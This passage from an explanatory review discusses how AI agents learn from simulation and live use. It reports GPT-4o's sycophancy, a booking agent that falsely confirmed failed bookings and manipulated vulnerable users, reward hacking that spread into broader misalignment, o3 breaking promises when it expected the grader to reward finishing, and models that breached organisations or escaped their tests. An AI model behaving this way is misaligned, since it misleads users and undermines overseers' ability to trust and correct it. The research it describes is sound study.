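The four agents that did well with the improved judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though their lessons remained almost free of failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so these agents learned from about 2 attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the agents that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Limiting an agent with perfect feedback to two lessons a day would help to find out.

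Learning from correct lessons can also weaken other skills. In τ²-bench, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents that learned from true outcomes practised airline and retail tasks. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded more often. Their airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but retail fell from 11% to 6% and telecom, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Only the fall in telecom is large enough to take seriously, given three deployments, small exams and no untrained agent for comparison. A live service could easily cause the same imbalance if most successful conversations concern the same few requests.

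Other experiments showed much less forgetting. After training with SRE on DEAL's workspace tasks, the Gemma model averaged 52.9 on seven general tests, the same as before. Dong and colleagues found that their model kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions when it trained on its own responses, but lost some when it trained on responses written by the teacher. Neither the source of the responses nor the size of the model can fully explain the difference, because Kongsilp's agents also trained on their own attempts, and Dong and colleagues also used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues tested for forgetting with general questions, and tested each agent's practical skills only on work similar to its training, so they could have missed a loss like the one in telecom. A company that updates an agent in use should keep testing it on the jobs it rarely gets.

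### Learning from the work users keep

Code completion requires much less guessing about users' reactions, because programmers correct bad suggestions themselves. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a completion model at Tencent on corrections programmers made during their own work. Echo records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever code is now between those two parts as the correct completion. A language model shortens this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model learns to imitate the shortened version.

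Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this figure just by making fewer suggestions, but the model's share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Users outside the company showed similar gains. The five-month figures compare one period with another, so other changes in the product may have contributed.

Echo's model makes one suggestion at a time. The finished code shows an agent what it should have produced, but not which files it should have read or which tests it should have run on the way. The finished code may also be a quick fix that the programmer doesn't want repeated.

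Records from real use can improve an agent without training. Replit says it uses production records to improve its coding agent's tools and instructions. Such changes can't cause the forgetting that Kongsilp measured, because they leave the model's weights unchanged.

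## Wrong rewards: user approval in GPT-4o and graders in simulated tasks

When a company trains a shared model on users' reactions, a mistake in the reward affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never rated anything. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days.

GPT-4o was used as a chat model, so each answer was a single step that a user could read in full and rate. The case still matters for agents because Cursor and OpenClaw-RL also turn users' reactions into rewards. An agent's users usually see less of its work than a chatbot's users do, so they are more likely to approve bad work.

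### A new reward from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

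Each change had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right).

A new signal can do this even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose a user wants to put their savings into a bad business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer wins 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.64. The preferred answer switches at about 29%, so a modest change in the weights can change which answer the model learns to give.

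These numbers are invented. OpenAI hasn't published its own or reported a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

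### Why the release tests looked good

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But this test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked as designed. Cursor's A/B test of Composer has a similar weakness, because it measures surviving edits and dissatisfied replies, which resemble the reactions Composer trains on.

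No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company gave more weight to the favourable metrics than to the testers' impressions.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

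This gives some support to Cursor's argument that real users expose a bad reward, since a few days of general use revealed what the tests had missed. But users' ratings had probably encouraged the behaviour, and the people in the A/B test had approved of it. A company with a few hundred customers might have waited much longer for clear complaints.

OpenAI said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned a trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

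OpenAI also planned to base its training more heavily on long-term satisfaction. That addresses the cause more directly, but it is hard to combine with frequent updates. Someone who follows bad advice may take months to regret it, and by then the company may have updated the model several times.

### A booking agent that hid its failures

Researchers had warned of this problem before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training. After each round of conversations, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation to make the model's well-rated replies more likely and its badly rated ones less likely. This method can learn from individually rated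 replies, the kind of feedback a live service collects.

In one of the four settings, a booking service, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

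When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the agent stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer them away from booking instead. A company could catch the false confirmations by checking its own database, as τ-bench does. Talking a customer out of a trip is harder to catch, because the database correctly shows no booking.

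In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about problems such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users give good ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. The descriptions of this 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged this group's harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned the same distinction without any mention of gullibility in the descriptions, so subtler differences between the groups were enough.

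A small group like this hardly affects the averages that a developer watches. If vulnerable users make up 2% of the total and approve of 90% of encouraging replies but only 50% of careful ones, giving encouraging replies only to them raises overall approval by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a slight improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data, but it made the model look better on the tests.

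The experiment is now two years old, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. Its users were also simulated, with rules that made some of them reward harmful replies. It shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are among real people. Simulated ratings can't establish how common they are, since the simulated customers in τ-bench rated agents more generously than people did. The booking result depends less on the assumption that such users exist, because any customer may approve of an agent whose failure they can't see.

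### Cheating that spreads beyond the task

Rewards in simulated tasks usually come from a grader, which is either a program or a judge model. Flattery doesn't affect a program, but a program checks only what its designers thought to check. Live training has similar gaps, as Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions showed. In simulation, developers can at least correct the grader and run the same tasks again.

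The harm to the model may be harder to contain. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to exploit its rewards in coding environments can start behaving badly in other situations too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the likely reason, which is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal in itself, separate from doing the task properly.

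The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting. Exploiting the reward then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat in general.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar results from a separate experiment. Models that learned to exploit their rewards became more misaligned on other tests, while models that never learned this did not. With inoculation prompts, models that exploited their rewards scored about as well as those that never had. The researchers also tried to convey the same message through invented documents that described exploiting rewards as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief even in debates and under hostile questioning, but learning to exploit its rewards still made it more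 misaligned on other tests.

Inoculation leaves the faulty reward in place, so the agent can still learn to exploit it and do poor work. Højmark and colleagues add that inoculation can have unwanted effects on behaviour elsewhere. Developers who know of a gap in a grader should therefore close it, and use inoculation mainly to limit the damage from gaps they haven't found.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

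A model can also aim for high grades without cheating. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. Their behavior differs only when the grader rewards something else or when nobody is grading.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for this by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, these documents state that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both styles work equally well. The researchers then count how often each copy uses single quotation marks:

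gap = rate when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The team applied this test to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

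Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
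|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did in the first column. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty therefore made little difference, but learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise most of the time. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was honest, although its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

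Training a model to exploit rewards strengthened the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used to build Composer 2, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have encouraged grader-pleasing, or the test may have failed to detect it. The test relies on invented documents, and the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that a model can express a belief acquired from such documents without its behaviour changing as expected. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party.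 It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader.

### A prediction about varied training

The o3 results compare less training with more, so they don't show how training on a few environments differs from training on many. A developer who uses something like Agent World Model has to choose between those two, and the main evidence on that choice so far is mathematical.

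Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tested the framework on several models and training setups. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to predict that more varied training makes an AI model more likely to seek reward.

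The essay's prediction is plausible when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose an agent gets 10,000 attempts in total. With 10 environments, it gets 1,000 attempts in each, enough to learn many of each environment's rules. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 attempts in each. But a habit of working out what the grader will check could be useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, so adding environments gives it an advantage over skills that work in only one.

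*Physics of RL* sets out conditions under which reward-seeking would spread. It divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. In the simplest model of this kind, if p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, then

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with the reasoning and r₀ the average without it. If the reasoning brings no extra reward, p stays where it is. The essay's fuller model also lets the agent improve at both kinds of attempt and carry what it learns from one environment to another. In its simulations, reasoning about reward could take over even if it was very rare at the start, as long as there were enough environments.

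This result holds only if such reasoning brings more reward on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at the task does nothing for attempts that involve reasoning about reward. Its simulations solved equations and trained no language model. They also ran until the skills stopped improving, so they don't test a fixed budget.

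The same pressure should favour useful general habits, such as reading error messages or checking a record before changing it. One reader of the essay points out that arithmetic also works almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. So the prediction is a poor reason to go back to training in a single environment. In AgentGym-RL's follow-up study, agents trained that way learned little that helped in other environments.

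### Many environments with one grader

Developers can reduce r₁ − r₀, the extra reward from thinking about the grader. It should be small if every grader checks exactly what the task requires, but may be large if all the graders share a weakness. Agent World Model trained agents in 526 environments, but GPT-5 judged the attempts in all of them. An agent that learned what leads GPT-5 to judge an attempt favorably could have used this in every environment, and adding more applications would have varied the tasks but not the judge. Using several different judges, and relying on the final state of the database where possible, would reduce the reward for such a habit.

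Live use has the same structure, because Cursor's users bring a huge variety of requests but the company's own software converts all their reactions into rewards. If the prediction is right, this variety could also favour a general habit of pleasing the user, although nobody has measured this in Composer.

Better graders may not be enough, because an agent that aims for approval can score as well as one that aims to do the job. Developers therefore also need measures that are not part of the reward, like those that exposed cheating at Cursor and Poolside. A company with a booking agent could count how many customers cancel or dispute a booking within a month. In simulation, it could repeat the test by Højmark and colleagues at several points during training.

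Researchers could also use that test to check the prediction about variety. They would train copies of one model on 10, 100 or 500 environments, with the same amount of computation and the same grader, and compare how strongly each copy follows the grader. Repeating the experiment with a different grader for each group of environments would show whether varied graders weaken this tendency.

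## The argument that no simulator is large enough, and the replies

Developers can correct a faulty grader or add a missing feature to a simulator once they know about the problem. Some researchers think this work can never end, because the world will always contain more than any simulator does. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from the world. Two of the best-known advocates of this view are David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

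### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, divides the recent history of AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", programs mastered Go, chess and video games by trial and error, but they didn't progress from these closed problems to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. In the era of human data, language models learned a huge range of skills by imitating people, but imitation makes it hard for them to go beyond what people already know. Silver and Sutton expect that agents will next learn from their own experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data.

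This experience would come in streams that last for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice as it learned what worked. τ-bench resets its simulated airline after every booking, so the agent never sees how the trip turned out.

The rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of an action. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on experts' guesses can't discover ideas that the experts underrate.

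By this standard, a thumbs-up from someone who has just read ChatGPT's advice is closer to a guess about whether the advice will help than to a consequence of following it, so a grounded reward might have avoided some of GPT-4o's flattery. But Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes "likes", alongside profit and exam results, and a signal that comes from real events can still reward the wrong behaviour.

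Silver and Sutton propose letting users shape the reward. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step count into one number for the agent to maximise. The network would then adjust how it combines them according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many bad rewards gradually, though they don't guarantee it. The correction depends on users noticing the harm, and the simulated customers who thanked an agent for a failed booking didn't notice the failure.

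The essay gives simulation a substantial role. A scientific agent could run simulations before it suggests a real experiment, and its reward for finding a stronger material could come partly from a materials simulator. Agents would also learn world models to predict the results of their actions, and correct these models as they went.

The essay's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker can be reset and copied as freely as any simulator, but it isn't a simplified version of a real environment, because a proof that passes is a real proof. AlphaProof therefore shows how much an agent can learn from its own attempts, but not what it gains by moving from a resettable environment to one with real customers.

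### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Sutton generalized the case against simulators in 2024 with the big world hypothesis. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. An approximation that suits one part of the world needs updating when the agent moves to another.

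Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers won't solve this because they also make the world more complex. Better sensors record more detail, which is harder to simulate. Other agents improve too. A simulator can imitate a beginner at Go by playing almost at random, but to imitate a champion program, it has to reproduce the program's strategy. An airline's simulator would face the same problem if customers began sending their own AI agents to negotiate refunds.

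Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn the idea into mathematics. Let n be an agent's capacity, the amount of information about its past that it can keep, and let L(n) be the lowest average prediction error that any agent of that capacity can achieve. In a big world,

L(n) ∝ 1/nᵏ

for some positive k. If k is 1, halving the error takes twice the capacity, and if k is 0.5, it takes four times as much. The error never reaches zero. Kumar and colleagues also require that the best agent of any fixed capacity never stops learning. They show that if new observations keep bringing information about the future that the agent lacks, an agent that stops learning must keep making errors it could have reduced. The result says nothing about how large these errors are for a booking agent, or whether a person could fix them by other means.

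Kumar and colleagues want a simulator with these properties so that researchers can test learning methods on a small scale. Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The program is tiny, yet it can carry out any computation, and an agent that sees only part of the row always has more to learn.

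### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sonya Huang asked Sutton about synthetic data, which developers generate to supplement training data from the internet. Sutton called it "a big mistake", arguing that a little program can generate only a small and wrong world.

Rule 110 is a counterexample to the first half of Sutton's objection, that a synthetic world will be too small, because a very small program produces a world too big for any agent. But Rule 110 contains nothing about airline customers, so an agent could study it forever without learning to handle a complaint. The second half of the objection, that the synthetic world will be wrong, is therefore more serious for developers.

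Javed added that people remain the bottleneck because someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. For a drone that navigates by echo like a bat, experts would first have to work out what good data look like. Language models have eased this bottleneck for ordinary software. GPT-5 wrote the thousand applications in Agent World Model, for example, but it could do so because it had learned from people how shops and playlists work.

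Huang objected that several self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and then adapt to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers repeatedly repair those simulators after comparing them with reality, and asked why the agent couldn't do this itself. Javed also said that learning from simulation obviously has value, as long as agents use "simulators they make themselves".

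The disagreement is therefore narrower than "a big mistake" suggests. Both sides accept simulators and want them corrected against reality, but they differ over whether engineers or the agent should make the corrections. Trace2World supports their shared view, since its agents' gains carried over to real phones much better when the builders had checked the simulated apps against recordings.

Javed and Sutton also have a stake in the answer, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

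*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more hopeful platonic representation hypothesis. Proponents of the latter observe that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and infer that the models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If so, simulators built from such models could keep getting closer to the real world. But models with similar representations can still be wrong about the same details. For example, they may all encode how airlines work in general but not which flights have seats today.

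A simulator can be far smaller than the world and still contain what the agent needs to practise. MobileGym's imitation apps left out much of what the real apps do, but most of the measured improvement still carried over to the real ones. A company can therefore use a simulator without first settling whether any simulator is large enough.

### Four kinds of change after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a more practical case. They argue that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual wherever the system keeps receiving a usable reward after release and can't reach the best possible policy beforehand. They name four ways in which the world changes on a deployed agent, illustrated here with an airline:

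- **The agent's own actions change it.** If the agent grants refunds easily, more customers ask for them.
- **The environment changes for other reasons.** Demand rises before holidays, and the booking software gets an update.
- **The goals change.** A new regulation takes effect, or management decides that speed matters more than it did.
- **New situations arise.** A customer makes a request that nobody foresaw.

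Their best evidence comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using reinforcement learning that updates from live results. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft reported millions of additional rides a year, more than $30 million in extra annual revenue and faster pickups. To test the system, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies, since two versions running side by side would have competed for the same drivers.

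Lyft's problem suits live learning unusually well. The company makes hundreds of millions of matches a year and soon learns how each one turned out, and a bad match usually wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. An agent that rebooks flights handles fewer cases, gets feedback more slowly, and makes more serious mistakes.

The four changes show that a deployed system has to keep adapting, but not that its weights have to be trained on interactions with live users. When an airline changes its baggage rules, someone can edit the written policy that a language agent reads, and the agent can follow the new rule the same day. Engineers can also make the same change in the simulator and retrain the agent. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people usually decide when to do it, so performance declines until someone notices. They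 also leave open whether an agent can adapt for long periods through the text in its prompt alone.

The case for live learning is stronger when requests are unforeseen or customers change in response to the agent, because nobody knows in advance what to add to the policy or the simulator. Even then, engineers can copy a surprising request into the simulator after it first occurs.

### What learning in the world requires

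Real situations can't be reset. Behdin and colleagues model this by letting the environment's response depend on the whole history so far, so the agent can never return to an earlier moment. This describes a real customer well, but it rules out the repeated attempts that GRPO compares.

Feedback can be late, rare or missing. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an assistant that teaches Spanish. With one exam a term, each student supplies about three rewards a year, often weeks or months after the lessons they test. Silver and Sutton expect such delays to slow AI's self-improvement. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a reward that developers can trust. They point out that a robot vacuum cleaner can get a score for everything it does in an instrumented factory but only occasional feedback in a home.

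Learning from real use also requires users' consent. The health assistant would need months of data on someone's sleep, heart rate and diet. A person might share this data for personal advice but refuse to let the company use it to train a model for other people. If someone later withdraws consent, the company can delete the records but can't cleanly remove their influence from the model's weights.

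Javed would prefer to let each person teach a separate copy of the model, which would keep one user's data out of everyone else's assistant. But Javed says that updating a whole model on one example badly damages what it already knows, and that Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure gives each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives, and keeps adding new random units to the network so it can keep learning. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and Oak Lab hopes to do so in the next few years.

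Finally, a model that keeps changing needs constant testing. Suppose a company updates its agent every day, 2% of the updates do harm, and its tests catch 90% of the harmful ones. The company will produce about seven harmful updates a year, and its tests will miss one roughly every sixteen months. Gradual decline is harder to catch, because each version may look almost as good as the one before. Some of Kongsilp's simulated agents did well for two weeks but had lost most of their gains by day 60, so a company should also compare each new version with a much older one.

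Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model isn't safe either, because the world changes and old test results become less informative. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the agent behaves unexpectedly. The fallback limits further damage, but it doesn't correct the bookings the agent has already got wrong.

### When practice should move to real use

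A simple calculation shows why agents usually start in simulation. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. All but the last are failures, so the average number of failures before the first success is

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p

At p = 0.05 this is 19 failures, and at p = 0.8 it is 0.25.

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, c the harm from one real failure, and s the cost of one simulated attempt, whether or not it succeeds. On average, one success then costs c(1 − p)/p in real use and s/p in simulation. The table uses c = $5 and s = $0.50.

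| Success rate p | Failures before first success | Cost per success, real use | Cost per success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | $95.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | $1.25 | $0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $0.26 | $0.53 |

Real practice becomes cheaper when c(1 − p) < s, or

p > 1 − s/c

which is 90% in this example. If a failure does less harm than a simulated attempt costs, the threshold is below zero and the agent can learn from real use immediately. This may be true of a code suggestion that a programmer can ignore, as with Cursor's Tab.

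So far, the calculation assumes that both kinds of attempt teach the agent equally well, which Sutton and Javed would deny. If one real attempt teaches as much as v simulated ones, the threshold becomes

p > 1 − vs/c

The agent in the example should move to real use at 80% instead of 90% if v = 2, and at 50% if v = 5. In these terms, the big world hypothesis is the claim that v is large. The value of v probably also rises during training, because an agent that solves nearly every simulated task has little left to learn in simulation.

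The harm from a failure matters just as much. If a mistake means a wasted $400 ticket, then even with v = 2 the agent should wait until it succeeds 99.75% of the time. But if an employee checks each booking before payment, so that a failure costs only $2 of their time, the threshold falls to 50%. The company can therefore start learning from real requests much earlier if it makes failures cheap.

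The threshold applies to the success rate in real use, which may be lower than the rate in simulation. With c = $5 and v = 2, an agent that scores 90% in simulation looks ready. If it succeeds only 70% of the time with real customers, each attempt causes $1.50 of harm on average, which is more than the $1 cost of simulated practice that teaches as much. The company should first measure the real rate on a small number of supervised cases.

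The model holds p constant, although the agent improves with practice, so it overstates the losses from a long run of early failures. It leaves out the value of successful real work, which favours moving to real deployment earlier, and the cost of building the simulator, which matters most when the agent will use it for only a few attempts. It also assumes that someone can tell success from failure.

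A single p can hide large differences between tasks. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its requests may handle seat changes almost perfectly but fail most requests involving a bereavement fare. The company could apply the threshold to each kind of request separately and keep the rare ones in simulation for longer. A single c is also misleading if most failures are trivial but one in ten thousand is a disaster, because a short trial will probably contain only the trivial ones.

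Simulated failures can also have real effects when the environment has network access, although the model treats them as harmless. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, weeks after OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). OpenAI reported two more models leaving their tests in August (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

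Lastly, the formula adds up costs that fall on different people. The company pays for simulated attempts, while its customers bear much of the harm from real failures. Suppose a wrong booking costs a customer $50 and the company only $5 in staff time. With v = 1, the threshold is 90% if the company counts only its own costs. Including the customer's loss raises it to about 99%.
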